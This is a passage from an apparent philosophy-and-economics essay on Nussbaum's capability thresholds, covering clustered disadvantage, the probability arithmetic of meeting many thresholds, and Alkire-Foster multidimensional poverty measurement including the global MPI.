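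Wolff and de-Shalit began with Nussbaum's ten items. After talking to people who work in social policy, they added three more: doing good to others, living within the law, and understanding the law. Their example of someone unable to live within the law is a low-paid father who can give his children decent food and clothes only by evading tax or buying goods he knows are stolen. He can't complain about his position without risking arrest.

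They then tested the longer list in interviews with 38 adults, about two thirds in Israel and the rest in England, and later with about 60 more in Israel. They chose people who either received or provided welfare services, such as patients and doctors, or unemployed people and social workers. In the first round, interviewees named the most important functionings without prompting and then commented on a card listing fourteen. One was a dummy, "complete independence" from other people's help, included partly to catch anyone who was just approving everything on the card.

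When interviewees had to pick the three most important capabilities, six stood out: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, affiliation, control over one's environment, and senses, imagination and thought. Most interviewees thought relations with other species were unimportant, though someone who had been homeless said that looking after a dog teaches homeless people to take responsibility.

The sample was small and not random, and Wolff and de-Shalit claim no statistical significance. They also had to interpret the answers. Many people said "housing", for instance, which Wolff and de-Shalit usually counted as control over one's environment, although Nussbaum puts shelter under bodily health. The interviews are decent evidence that people who know hardship well care about most of what is on Nussbaum's list, but weaker evidence about where one item ends and the next begins. People's choice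 of a top three also does not show whether a society could be just without the rest.

### Who is worst off?

Disadvantages cluster when people who do badly on one functioning tend to do badly on others. Wolff and de-Shalit compare ranking people to scoring a decathlon. If one athlete is far better in nine events and another is better only in the shot-put, almost any scoring system will put the first athlete ahead. Similarly, if certain groups come near the bottom under almost every weighting of the functionings, a government can identify them as worst off without settling the weights. This is close to Sen's intersection approach, but it requires agreement among most weightings rather than all.

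If the ranking changes whenever the weights change, nobody is clearly worst off. Wolff and de-Shalit regard this as a mark of an equal society, so they want governments to "decluster" disadvantage.

Declustering disadvantages can conflict with requiring people to meet every threshold. Imagine a town of 100 people and a standard with ten thresholds. Ten people fall below each threshold, making 100 shortfalls in total. If the same ten people have all the shortfalls, the other 90 are above every threshold. If each resident has exactly one, nobody is clearly worst off, but nobody is above every threshold either. Wolff and de-Shalit would not recommend sharing out shortfalls like this, because they think absolute levels matter too. They want governments to remove the causes of clustering, which should reduce the total number of shortfalls.

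### Fertile functionings and corrosive disadvantages

Wolff and de-Shalit look for these causes in corrosive disadvantages, which tend to cause other disadvantages, and fertile functionings, which tend to secure other functionings. In a later reply to Nussbaum, they gave drug addiction, homelessness and perhaps uncontrollable debt as examples of corrosive disadvantages. Their main candidate for a fertile functioning is affiliation, in the sense of having friends and a supportive community.

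Nussbaum welcomes both ideas and applies them to Vasanti, for whom domestic violence was corrosive and access to credit was fertile. But she complains that Wolff and de-Shalit do not clearly distinguish functioning from capability. She asks whether the good effects come from having friends or being able to make them, and suspects that "alliteration has superseded theoretical clarity".

Whether a benefit comes from having a capability or from the functioning itself probably differs from case to case. An old man who could easily have friends but prefers to live alone will have nobody to check on him in a heat wave, so the capability alone doesn't protect him. In Nussbaum's example, a woman who owns land has somewhere to go if her husband hits her, and having that option may protect her even if she never leaves. A government could therefore meet a standard based on capabilities by giving everyone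 the opportunity for friendship and still not get the improvements in health that friendship brings, because some people will choose solitude.

Nussbaum calls corrosive disadvantage the "flip side" of fertile capability, but Wolff and de-Shalit deny that the two mirror each other. Living in constant fear of assault damages most of a person's life, but being safe from assault may not bring any further advantage. Removing a disadvantage also may not undo the others it caused. If a boy becomes addicted to drugs because his parents abused him, ending the abuse may not end the addiction.

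Income may be another example. Wolff and de-Shalit discuss Susan Mayer's research on why poor children in the United States do worse than rich ones. She calculated that doubling the incomes of the poorest fifth of families, from an average of $10,000 to $20,000 in 1992 dollars, would cut the overall high school dropout rate only from 17.3% to 16.1%. Severe poverty can be corrosive even if extra money beyond basic needs does little to repair the damage.

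### How dependence changes the joint probability

The town's arithmetic also applies to possible futures. Suppose there are ten thresholds and a future has a 90% chance of meeting each one. It misses one threshold on average no matter how the misses are related, but its chance of meeting all ten can be anywhere from 0 to 90%, depending on how much the misses cluster.

The chance is 90% if all the misses fall in the same tenth of futures. It is zero if they never coincide, because each threshold then rules out a different tenth of futures, and ten tenths leave nothing. More generally, if a future meets each of n thresholds with probability p, the joint probability must satisfy

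max(0, 1 − n(1 − p)) ≤ joint probability ≤ p

Independence gives 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, which is just one value in this range.

The range is much narrower if each threshold is very likely to be met. With ten thresholds at 99%, the joint probability is between 90% and 99%, so it hardly matters whether the misses are independent. Dependence also matters less when one threshold is much harder to meet than the others, since the joint probability can't exceed the chance of meeting the hardest one. In the earlier example, with nine thresholds at 99% and one at 30%, the joint probability is between 21% and 30%.

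Misses may coincide because they have a shared cause. Suppose there is an 8% chance of a common collapse, such as a ruinous civil war, that puts a society below all ten thresholds. Otherwise it meets each threshold independently with probability 0.978. Its chance of meeting any particular threshold is still about 90%:

0.92 × 0.978 ≈ 0.90

But its chance of meeting all ten is now

0.92 × 0.978¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

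This is more than twice the figure for independent misses. With twenty thresholds the gap is wider still, at 59% against 12%.

The same collapse makes a society far more likely to miss many thresholds at once. If misses were independent, a society would miss five or more of the ten thresholds about 0.17% of the time. In the shared-cause model this happens 8% of the time, and the society then almost always misses all ten. Clustering also leaves fewer societies that miss only one or two.

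### Capabilities that compete

Misses can also be less likely to coincide than they would be by chance. Suppose ten public services share a budget, and each must have full funding for people to meet one of the thresholds. The money covers all ten services in 20% of futures, nine in 60% and eight in the remaining 20%, and every service is equally likely to go short. The average number of shortfalls is

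0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1

so each service again has a 90% chance of full funding. But all ten have it in only 20% of futures, compared with 35% if the misses were independent. Paying for one service takes money from another, so the shortfalls are spread over more futures.

A shared budget can also raise the joint probability of meeting every minimum. If the budget covers all of them in 90% of futures and none in the other 10%, the joint probability is 90%. When budgets are nearly the same size everywhere, spending on one minimum leaves less for the others, which lowers the joint probability. But wealth is a shared cause of meeting the minimums, so the joint probability rises when some societies are rich and others are destitute.

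Individuals face similar trade-offs. In the Chicago heat wave of 1995, which killed 739 people, some residents of dangerous neighbourhoods risked death from heat by staying indoors with their windows shut because they were afraid of crime. A richer person with air conditioning could have been safe from both. So poverty can make disadvantages cluster across a population, even though poor people often have to give up one thing to keep another.

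### How strong is the clustering?

Ideally, Wolff and de-Shalit would have measured clustering with a survey that included two objective measures and one subjective measure of each functioning. No such survey existed, so they used research that others had done for other purposes.

Some of the associations are large. After adjusting for age, white Americans with little social contact died at twice the rate of those with a lot, and in Sweden the ratio was four to one. In Israel in 2002, unemployment was 14.3% among people with at most four years of education and 4.5% among those with sixteen or more. People who were in poor health, homeless and without access to work were nine times as likely to use drugs as people with none of these problems.

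Even a strong association between disadvantages may change the probability of meeting every threshold less than one would expect. Suppose 10% of people miss a threshold for education and 10% miss one for employment, and those who miss the first are three times as likely to miss the second. Then 25% of people below the education threshold also miss the employment threshold, compared with about 8% of everyone else. The share of people who meet both thresholds is 82.5%, compared with 81% if the two disadvantages were independent.

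The effect grows with the number of thresholds. The next table uses the shared-cause model with ten thresholds, and a future has a 90% chance of meeting each one. The first column compares futures that miss a given threshold with futures that meet it.

| How much likelier they are to miss another | Chance of a common collapse | Meets all ten | Misses five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No likelier (independence) | 0% | 35% | 0.2% |
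| 2 times as likely | 1% | 38% | 1.1% |
| 3 times as likely | 1.8% | 41% | 1.9% |
| 9 times as likely | 4.7% | 54% | 4.7% |
| 37 times as likely | 8% | 74% | 8% |

An 8% chance of collapse therefore implies much stronger clustering than any of these studies found. Twofold to fourfold associations would raise the joint probability from 35% to only 38–44%. Even the ninefold figure, which compares people who have three disadvantages with people who have none, would raise it to only 54%.

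These figures are rough, because the studies did not use Nussbaum's thresholds and real clustering does not come from a single collapse. They also leave out dependence caused by overlaps in the wording of Nussbaum's list, such as its three mentions of free speech. Still, they suggest that the minimums are not independent, and that acceptable futures may still be uncommon after correcting for this.

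### Correlation and causation

Few of these studies can establish what causes what. Researchers in Israel followed people who were 70 in 1990. By 2002, 61% of those who had said they felt lonely had died, compared with 29% of the rest. Wolff and de-Shalit take this as evidence that affiliation is fertile. But people who are already ill may find it harder to see their friends and also die sooner, so illness could explain part of the difference.

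Eric Klinenberg's study of the Chicago heat wave is better evidence. Wolff and de-Shalit report its finding that, in equally poor neighbourhoods, people survived more often if they lived with others, had regular visitors, or could spend the day somewhere safe and cool, such as a café. Differences in poverty are therefore less likely to explain who survived, though neighbourhoods can differ in other ways.

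Orit Nuttman-Shwartz and Rachel Dekel interviewed about 180 people in an Israeli town and a kibbutz that had come under rocket fire. Feeling attached to their community was the only thing they found that predicted who coped and who became depressed. However, those who coped also described their attachment in stronger terms after the attacks, so coping well may have strengthened it. In their reply to Nussbaum, Wolff and de-Shalit say only that they "speculated" that affiliation is fertile, and that degree of caution seems about right.

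Causes can also run in both directions. Disability makes it harder to find work, but Tania Burchardt followed a group of people over several years and found that those who were poor or out of work were also more likely to become disabled later. Because the poverty or unemployment came first, it is less plausible that disability explains the whole association, although something else might still cause both.

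A randomised trial deals with most of these problems. In *A Multifaceted Program Causes Lasting Progress for the Very Poor*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2015) tested a "graduation programme", which is meant to help households leave extreme poverty for good. The programme gave people an asset they could earn money from, temporary support for day-to-day spending, training, coaching, encouragement to save, and health education or services.

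The trial had 10,495 participants in six countries, who were randomly assigned to be offered the programme or not. When the programme ended, Banerjee and colleagues found gains in ten areas, including income, food security, health and political involvement. After three years, gains remained in eight of the ten. Since the groups differed only by chance at the start, the programme very likely caused these gains.

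The trial does not show that one gain led to the others. The programme included help with both income and health, so each may have improved separately. The increase in political involvement is more suggestive, because none of the main components was aimed at politics. People with more money and confidence may have had more time for public life, or the coaching may have encouraged them directly. To find out, researchers would have to give some households only the asset and others only the coaching.

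An average gain in every area also doesn't show that more people cleared every threshold. One family might have eaten better while another got more involved in politics. A very poor household can also improve a lot and still be below all ten minimums.

A government that wants to intervene needs to know whether one disadvantage causes another. If loneliness merely accompanies illness, opening clubs for pensioners will not help them live longer. But estimating the joint probability doesn't require knowing the causes, as long as the pattern stays the same. Lonely people would still be more likely to die early, whatever the reason.

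### From persons to societies

Nearly all of this evidence concerns individuals, but the threshold argument is about whole societies. A society fails Nussbaum's standard whether ten people miss every threshold or a hundred people miss one each, so clustering among its citizens doesn't affect whether it passes. The odds of meeting every threshold would rise if societies that secure one capability for everyone also tended to secure the others for everyone.

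Disadvantages that cluster in individuals need not cluster in countries. Suppose several countries have equal budgets, and in each of them the poorest villagers are both ill and illiterate. Countries that spend more on clinics have less left for schools, so the ones that achieve good health for all are less likely to achieve literacy for all. Someone who studied only individuals would wrongly expect countries with good health care to have good schooling too.

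Nussbaum's examples suggest that societies often succeed in one area while failing in another. She says some Indian states are open to anyone who wants to take part in politics but are terrible at providing basic health care and education. Repressive states with good schools have the opposite problem. These cases show that clustering isn't perfect, but societies could still have a substantial tendency to succeed or fail on several thresholds together. War, corruption and the collapse of a tax system can damage schools, hospitals and courts at once. To measure that tendency, researchers would need to compare many societies on every threshold and account for the influence neighbouring countries have on one another.

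We can't observe many long-run futures and count how often political freedom survives without good health, and present societies may be a poor guide if future institutions are very different. Independence and an 8% chance of collapse are therefore both assumptions. Without a reason to expect either competition or shared causes to dominate, we can be sure only of the simple bounds, which exclude very little when there are ten thresholds at 90%.

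If shared causes turn out to be important, preventing them could do much more good than one would guess from the joint probability. In the shared-cause model, removing the risk of collapse raises the chance of meeting all ten thresholds only from 74% to 80%. But it reduces the average number of missed thresholds from 1 to 0.22, because it prevents the futures in which people miss all ten.

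## Counting shortfalls: union, intersection and dual-cutoff rules

Statisticians who measure poverty face the same difficulty as anyone who applies Nussbaum's standard, because many people meet some thresholds and miss others. Is a woman poor if she never went to school but has good health and a decent house? The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a general method for answering such questions, and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) now uses it to count poor people across the developing world.

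### Who counts as poor

Alkire and Foster (2009), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, consider n people and d dimensions. They write yᵢⱼ for person i's achievement in dimension j, such as her years of schooling. Each dimension has a cutoff, zⱼ, which does the work of a threshold. A person is deprived in a dimension if her achievement is below the cutoff (yᵢⱼ < zⱼ), and her deprivation count, cᵢ, is the number of dimensions in which she is deprived. Whether she is poor overall depends on this count and on which rule one uses:

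- Union rule: she is poor if cᵢ ≥ 1.
- Intersection rule: she is poor if cᵢ = d.
- Dual-cutoff rule: she is poor if cᵢ ≥ k, where k is a second cutoff between 1 and d.

The dual-cutoff rule includes the other two, since k = 1 gives the union rule and k = d gives the intersection rule.

The names are confusing because they describe the poor, whereas Nussbaum's standard describes people who have enough. Let Dⱼ be the set of people who are deprived in dimension j, and Aⱼ the set who meet its threshold. The union rule counts everyone in D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ … ∪ D_d as poor. The people left over are those who meet every threshold:

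A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ A_d

The union rule counts people as poor if they miss any threshold, so they must meet every threshold to count as not poor. Under the intersection rule, meeting a single threshold is enough.

Alkire and Foster object that when there are many dimensions, the union rule will often class most of the population as poor, including people few would call poor. A single deprivation can have causes other than poverty, as when a rich man is in bad health. The rule is also of little use to an agency looking for the people in greatest need if it picks out nearly everybody. The intersection rule counts too few people as poor, since it excludes someone who is healthy but deprived in every other respect. In an earlier version of the paper, Alkire and Foster (2007) called the resulting estimates "untenably low".

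They do allow that the union rule would be quite intuitive if having enough in every dimension were essential for avoiding poverty. Nussbaum claims that having enough in every dimension is essential for justice. She could therefore accept that most people fall short in some dimension by her standard, and defend that result as accurate.

Researchers had used intermediate cutoffs before Alkire and Foster. In *Poor Britain* (1985), Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley counted people as poor if they had at least three of 26 deprivations, and a 2003 report on child poverty for UNICEF counted children with two or more as extremely poor. Alkire and Foster turned the idea into a general method with its own measures of how much poverty there is.

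### Four people and four dimensions

Suppose a village has four residents. The table gives their achievements, with shortfalls in bold.

| | Schooling (years) | Body mass index | Living space (m²) | Free time (hours a day) | Deprivation count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 6 | 18.5 | 8 | 2 | |
| Rosa | 10 | 22 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Sam | 8 | 24 | 15 | **1** | 1 |
| Tara | **3** | 21 | **6** | 3 | 2 |
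| Umar | **2** | **17** | **5** | 3 | 3 |

If k = 2, Tara and Umar are poor. The headcount ratio, H, is the share of people who are poor, so here it is 2/4, or 50%. Alkire and Foster also calculate A, the average share of the dimensions in which poor people are deprived. Tara is deprived in two of the four and Umar in three, so A is 62.5%. Multiplying the two gives the adjusted headcount ratio:

M₀ = H × A = 0.5 × 0.625 ≈ 0.31

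This is the number of deprivations among poor people divided by the number there would be if everyone were deprived in everything (5 out of 16).

| k | Who is poor | H | A | M₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (union) | Sam, Tara, Umar | 75% | 50% | 0.38 |
| 2 | Tara, Umar | 50% | 62.5% | 0.31 |
| 3 | Umar | 25% | 75% | 0.19 |
| 4 (intersection) | Nobody | 0% | – | 0 |

The adjustment matters when poor people become deprived in more ways. If Tara loses her free time as well, the headcount at k = 2 stays at 50%, because she was already poor, but M₀ rises to 0.38. Sam's lack of free time doesn't affect either figure at k = 2, because the method counts only the deprivations of people who are poor.

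A large surplus in one dimension does not help anybody escape poverty, either. However much living space Sam had, he would still be deprived until he got more free time. To that extent the method is consistent with Nussbaum's view that more of one capability cannot make up for a lack of another. At k = 2, though, Sam counts as non-poor even without more free time.

Neither H nor M₀ measures how far below a cutoff someone is. If Umar had no schooling instead of two years, both would stay the same. Alkire and Foster's adjusted poverty gap replaces each deprivation with the shortfall as a share of the cutoff, (zⱼ − yᵢⱼ)/zⱼ, so Umar's schooling counts as 4/6 and Tara's as 3/6. This measure would let a government see progress below the thresholds, which a pass-or-fail standard cannot show. But the measure needs a scale with a meaningful zero, and it is hard to say what half the threshold for religious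 freedom would be.

### The United States and Indonesia

Alkire and Foster tried the method on a 2004 survey of 45,884 American adults. They counted people as deprived if their income was below the poverty line, they described their health as fair or poor, they had no health insurance, or they had not finished high school. They also used a 2000 survey of 19,752 Indonesian adults, with three dimensions: household spending, body mass index and at least six years of schooling.

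The table shows the share of people who are poor at each value of k. The American figures follow from the adjusted headcount ratios that Alkire and Foster report for each group.

| k | Hispanic Americans | Black Americans | White Americans | Indonesians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 49% | 30% | 58% |
| 2 | 39% | 21% | 9% | 23% |
| 3 | 13% | 6% | 2% | 4% |
| 4 | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% | – |

Even with only three or four dimensions, the union rule counts more than half of Indonesians and about two thirds of Hispanic Americans as poor. Requiring a second deprivation cuts the Indonesian share by more than half. The three American groups rank in the same order whatever number of deprivations, k, is required, so one can tell which group is worst off without settling exactly who is poor.

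The Indonesian figures also allow a small test of whether misses are independent. Separately, 30.1% of adults were deprived in spending, 17.5% in body mass index and 36.4% in schooling. If these deprivations were independent, the share of people with none would be

0.699 × 0.825 × 0.636 ≈ 0.37

The actual share was 42%. Independence also implies that about 2% would have all three, whereas 3.9% did. Disadvantages therefore clustered in the expected direction. But the clustering doubled the share deprived in everything while adding only five percentage points to the share who met every threshold. (Like most evidence of clustering, this concerns individuals, not whole societies.)

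### The global Multidimensional Poverty Index

UNDP and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative publish an index that applies the dual-cutoff rule to household surveys. The latest edition, UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026), covers 108 countries. It has ten indicators in three dimensions, and each dimension has a third of the total weight:

| Dimension | Indicators | Weight of each |
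|---|---|---|
| Health | Nutrition, child mortality | 1/6 |
| Education | Years of schooling, school attendance | 1/6 |
| Standard of living | Cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing, assets | 1/18 |

A household's deprivation score is the sum of the weights of the indicators on which it is deprived. As Our World in Data explains, its members count as poor if the score is at least one third. The cutoff is therefore a share of the total weight rather than a number of deprivations. A family deprived only of electricity, clean water, adequate sanitation, clean cooking fuel and decent housing scores 5/18, or 28%, so it does not count as poor. A family whose only deprivation is that all its children are out of school does not count as poor either.

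Because the surveys collect much of their information by household, the index can hide differences between people who live together. If one child is undernourished, everyone in her household counts as deprived in nutrition. But nobody in a household counts as deprived in years of schooling if at least one member has completed six years. Vasanti, who could not read, would not have counted as deprived on this indicator if one of the brothers she lived with had finished primary school, even though she would still have fallen short of Nussbaum's standard.

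By this measure, 1.2 billion of the 6.3 billion people in these countries were poor, or 18.9%. More than half of the poor were children, and 616 million lived in sub-Saharan Africa. The total had risen for the first time since the index began in 2010. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) puts the increase since the previous update at 51.5 million. According to a news report, allAfrica's *Kenya*, 15.8 million of that came from revised population estimates in 95 countries with no new survey data, not from worsening conditions. In Angola and Zambia, the number of poor people rose even though the poverty rate fell, because the population grew faster than the rate declined.

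Khaama Press' *UN Report Finds 1.2 Billion People in Poverty* adds that nearly 952 million more people were vulnerable to poverty, meaning that they scored at least 20% but below one third on this index. Everyone who is poor or vulnerable is deprived in something, so the union rule would count at least 34% of the population as poor. The actual share must be higher, because the rule would also count a household whose only deprivation was cooking with charcoal.

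Afghanistan's poverty rate depends heavily on the second cutoff. With the official cutoff of one third, 64.9% of Afghans are poor. Another 19.9% are vulnerable, so lowering the cutoff to one fifth would raise the poverty rate to 84.8%. Raising it to one half, which the index uses for severe poverty, would reduce the rate to 39.1%.

### Ravallion's criticism

The economist Martin Ravallion objected to such indices in *On Multidimensional Indices of Poverty* (2011). Weights imply trade-offs, and he found some of this index's trade-offs very hard to accept. A child's death has a weight of 1/6, the same as cooking with wood, having no electricity and sharing a toilet with the neighbours combined. Ravallion doubted that anyone needed to combine such different things in a single number. He preferred a set of separate measures, often called a dashboard, such as the number of people who lack schooling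 and the number who are undernourished.

Alkire and Foster replied in *Understandings and Misunderstandings of Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (2011) that a dashboard leaves out whether the same people have several deprivations at once. In the earlier example of a town with 100 residents and ten thresholds, either ten people miss every threshold or each resident misses exactly one. A dashboard shows 10% of residents below each threshold in both cases. With k = 2, the poverty rate is 10% in the first case and zero in the second.

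Alkire and Foster regard the weights as value judgements that should be open to public criticism, and their method does not require any particular set. Once the poor are identified, M₀ can be broken down by dimension, so a government can see whether poor people mostly lack schooling or health care. In the American survey, this breakdown showed that poor Hispanic adults were especially likely to lack diplomas and health insurance. As a result, Hispanic people made up 47% of those with at least two deprivations, but only 38% of those below the income poverty line.

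Changing the weights can change how many people are counted as poor. When Alkire and Foster gave household spending half the total weight in the Indonesian data and set the second cutoff at half, the poverty rate was 34.6%, compared with 22.5% under equal weights and k = 2. Comparisons between countries seem less sensitive. Alkire et al. (2022) used data from 105 countries and found that the global index's ranking of them was robust to a range of plausible weights and cutoffs. This resembles Sen's intersection approach, which relies on comparisons that hold under every reasonable weighting.

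That result is reassuring to someone who wants to know which countries are poorest. It is a much weaker answer to Ravallion, because the index can misclassify many families in two countries without changing how those countries rank.

### Minimum deprivation bundles

Sam Jones showed in *Extending Multidimensional Poverty Identification* (2022) that different weights and cutoffs can identify exactly the same people as poor. The weights in the index are therefore a weaker guide to how much each deprivation matters than they appear.

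Suppose the global index gave each health and education indicator a weight of 17.5% instead of 16.7%, and each living-standards indicator 5% instead of 5.6%, while lowering the cutoff from 33.3% to 30%. Every household would keep its present status:

| Deprived in | Official score (cutoff 33.3%) | Alternative score (cutoff 30%) | Poor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two health or education indicators | 33.3% | 35% | Yes |
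| One of these and three living-standards indicators | 33.3% | 32.5% | Yes |
| One of these and two living-standards indicators | 27.8% | 27.5% | No |
| All six living-standards indicators | 33.3% | 30% | Yes |
| Five living-standards indicators | 27.8% | 25% | No |

Under the official weights, a child's death counts as much as three living-standards deprivations. Under the alternative it counts as much as three and a half. Nobody could tell from a list of poor households which weights the statisticians had used. (The choice would still affect M₀, which depends on the scores themselves.)

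Jones proposed describing the rule by its minimum deprivation bundles instead. A minimum bundle is a set of deprivations that makes someone poor, but would not if any one of them were removed. Two rules that count the same combinations of deprivations as poverty always have the same minimum bundles. The global index has 87: six pairs of health or education indicators, 80 combinations of one health or education indicator with three living-standards indicators, and the set of all six living-standards indicators. Nussbaum's conjunctive standard has ten, each containing a single shortfall.

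Bundles can also express rules that no set of weights can. Suppose we count a household as poor only if it has at least one deprivation in each of health, education and living standards. A household with undernourishment, too little schooling and no electricity would then be poor, and so would one with a child's death, a child out of school and dirty water. The weights on these six deprivations must therefore add up to at least twice the cutoff. But a household with undernourishment, a child's death and too little schooling would not be poor, because it has no deprivation in living standards. Neither would one with a child out of school, no electricity and dirty water, because it has no deprivation in health. These two households have the same six deprivations between them, so the six weights must also add up to less than twice the cutoff, which is impossible.

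Anyone who wants to relax Nussbaum's standard can therefore ask directly which combinations of shortfalls are intolerable, instead of assigning weights to bodily integrity and play. For example, a shortfall in bodily integrity might be a minimum bundle by itself, while a lack of play might count only together with another shortfall. People may find it easier to argue about such combinations than about whether play deserves a weight of 6% or 8%, though ten capabilities give 1,023 possible combinations to consider.

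### What tolerance does to the odds

Applying a dual-cutoff rule to futures instead of people makes a large difference to the argument that good futures are a narrow target. With ten independent thresholds and a 90% chance of meeting each, a future misses none of them 35% of the time. There are ten ways to miss exactly one, so the chance of missing at most one is

0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.35 + 0.39 = 0.74

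Tolerating a second miss raises it to 93%.

| Misses tolerated | 10 thresholds at 0.9 | 20 thresholds at 0.9 | 10 thresholds at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 12% | 11% |
| One | 74% | 39% | 38% |
| Two | 93% | 68% | 68% |
| Three | 99% | 87% | 88% |

Most futures that fail a strict standard in the first column fail it only narrowly. The argument therefore holds only if every item on the list is indispensable, and a long list of worthwhile things is not enough.

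The effect of a longer list also depends on whether the number of permitted misses grows with it. If the standard permits a fixed number of misses, adding a threshold can never let more futures pass. The global index instead permits a fixed proportion of the total weight to be missed, and under a proportional rule a longer list can make passing more likely. Suppose a future may miss up to a fifth of its thresholds and meets each one independently with probability 0.9. It passes 93% of the time with ten thresholds, 96% with twenty and 98% with forty, because the share missed tends to stay closer to one tenth as the list grows. If the probability of meeting each threshold is only 0.75, a longer list makes passing less likely, and the chance falls from 53% with ten thresholds to 41% with twenty. Under a proportional rule, a long list makes good futures rare only if futures usually miss a larger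 share of the thresholds than the rule permits.

When misses cluster, a future is more likely to meet all ten thresholds, but it can be less likely to pass a rule that allows some misses. If up to three misses are allowed, a future passes 99% of the time when misses are independent, but only 92% of the time in the earlier model with an 8% chance of a common collapse. A collapse puts a society below all ten thresholds at once, so it fails even if the rule allows a few misses.

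### Measuring poverty and owing people something

Poverty statisticians have good reasons to tolerate one or two shortfalls. One is that surveys contain errors. Suppose someone is above all ten thresholds, but each indicator has an independent 5% chance of wrongly recording her as deprived. The union rule will then count her as poor 40% of the time. Requiring two deprivations lowers this to 9%, and requiring three lowers it to about 1%.

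Surveys also tend to record functionings, whereas Nussbaum's thresholds concern capabilities. For example, a man may have little free time because he loves his work. Alkire and Foster suggest that there may be reason to set k at two or more if people who enjoy six functionings tend not to value a seventh. They add that a government with a limited budget can choose k to identify about as many people as it can afford to help.

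None of these reasons implies that a person with one real deprivation has no claim. If an official knows that Vasanti can't read and never had the chance to learn, her deprivation is neither a measurement error nor a free choice. On Nussbaum's view, the government still owes her an education, even if the official helps someone with five deprivations first.

Alkire and Foster write that k could be set at the union level if deprivation in each dimension were a terrible human rights abuse and the data were highly reliable, because human rights are each essential and have equal status. This reasoning largely applies to Nussbaum's list because she regards all ten capabilities as entitlements, although not every shortfall below her thresholds is a terrible abuse. A lack of parks, for example, probably isn't.

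A rule that ignores a single shortfall would also have strange consequences when the minimums are entitlements. With k = 2, a government could take one entitlement from every citizen, a different one in each region, and the poverty rate would remain zero. It could deny all women the vote as long as they had everything else. If one of these women then lost her home, the rule would count both shortfalls, even though denying her the vote had already wronged her.

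Someone could reply that a life can be good enough without any particular item on the list, and that only several shortfalls together are serious. This seems quite plausible for contact with nature, and not at all plausible for safety from violence. A mixed standard could reflect that by insisting on some thresholds and tolerating a miss among the others. If seven of the ten are indispensable and a future may miss one of the remaining three, its chance of passing is

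0.9⁷ × (0.9³ + 3 × 0.1 × 0.9²) ≈ 0.46

compared with 0.35 under the strict standard. The improvement is modest because most of the risk comes from the seven thresholds that allow no exceptions.

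## How high to set the thresholds as the list grows

We can make a long list easier to satisfy by allowing a miss or two, or by requiring every item but lowering the thresholds. The second premise of the threshold argument, that a future may well miss any given threshold, is much more plausible if the threshold is twelve years of schooling than if it is four.

### Aspirational or utopian

A "generous" threshold could be high, like a generous pension, or low, like a generous pass mark. Nussbaum calls her thresholds "ample", meaning that they guarantee people a great deal, so they are demanding. A lenient threshold is easy to reach and guarantees less.

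Nussbaum wants each country to choose a level that is "aspirational but not utopian". If the level is too high, no country can meet it under present conditions, and even ingenious governments will face tragic choices everywhere. If it is too low, countries will meet it easily while their citizens still lack what dignity seems to require. The people who write constitutions sometimes choose the level, but more often legislators and courts do.

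Nussbaum's own thresholds are quite demanding. She thinks no nation fully meets the list, and she points out in *Aspiration and the Capabilities List* that none fully meets its own constitution either. She thinks the list, like India's enforceable right to schooling, is difficult but not impossible to satisfy, and that people can't know what is achievable until they try. Even in 1970, she says, nobody would have guessed that same-sex marriage would be legal in the United States by 2015. But a high threshold is worthless if the government doesn't intend to meet it. North Korea's constitution, which she calls a showpiece, guarantees free speech.

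Nussbaum claims that each nation sets its own thresholds and that every nation fails to meet them. Peri Roberts (2013), in *Nussbaum's political liberalism*, examines both claims together. It is not obvious how both can be true, because a government could set each threshold at the level its citizens have already reached. The second claim therefore depends on limits to how low a nation may set its thresholds, and Nussbaum has tightened some of these limits. For instance, she now defends high and nearly uniform thresholds for freedom of speech, religion and association.

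For health and education, she thinks that no country should have to accept a lower threshold just because it is poorer. Rich countries would therefore owe poor ones help. But she insists that this help not bypass a poor country's own democracy, and she takes seriously the economist Angus Deaton's argument that aid usually does more harm than good. She admits that it is unclear how to achieve a uniform threshold in practice. If poor countries adopted one anyway, they would be more likely to miss it, and whether they met it would depend partly on what other governments did.

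If no nation now meets all ten thresholds, the second premise is reasonable for the present. That is weaker evidence about the long run, when societies may be much richer. If people raised every threshold as soon as they reached it, to keep it challenging, the premise would become true by definition, because no future would ever be acceptable. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a similar habit, in which people think one more thing would make their lives almost ideal, then raise their expectations when they get it.

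Nussbaum has a better reason for raising some thresholds. Adam Smith admired the elementary schooling that Scotland provided in the eighteenth century, but someone with only that much education today would be shut out of most jobs. People now need more schooling because work has changed, and they would need it even if nobody's expectations had risen.

### How far the thresholds must fall

Suppose someone keeps adding items to the list but wants to preserve an even chance that a future will meet all of them. If there are n independent thresholds and a future meets each with probability p, then pⁿ must equal 0.5, so

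p = 0.5^(1/n)

With ten thresholds, p must be 0.933. With a hundred it must be 0.993.

How much lower the thresholds have to be depends on how outcomes vary. Suppose the years of schooling that a society secures for every child follow a bell curve across possible futures, with an average of 10 years and a standard deviation of 2. About two thirds of outcomes are then between 8 and 12 years. If every other item on the list varies in the same way, the thresholds have to be as follows.

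| Number of thresholds | Chance needed on each | Standard deviations below average | Schooling threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 10 years |
| 10 | 93.3% | 1.5 | 7.0 years |
| 20 | 96.6% | 1.8 | 6.4 years |
| 100 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 5.1 years |

The first ten items lower the schooling threshold by three years, but the next ninety lower it by only about two more, because outcomes on a bell curve quickly become rarer further below average. Lowering a threshold from 1.5 to 2 standard deviations below average cuts the chance of missing it from 6.7% to 2.3%, and lowering it another half a standard deviation cuts the chance to 0.6%.

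A longer list need not make acceptable futures rarer, as long as somebody lowers the thresholds to compensate. Going from ten items to eleven would reduce each child's guaranteed schooling by about a month. But the other nine thresholds would also have to fall, and the combined reduction may be large even if each one is small.

### When severe failures are common

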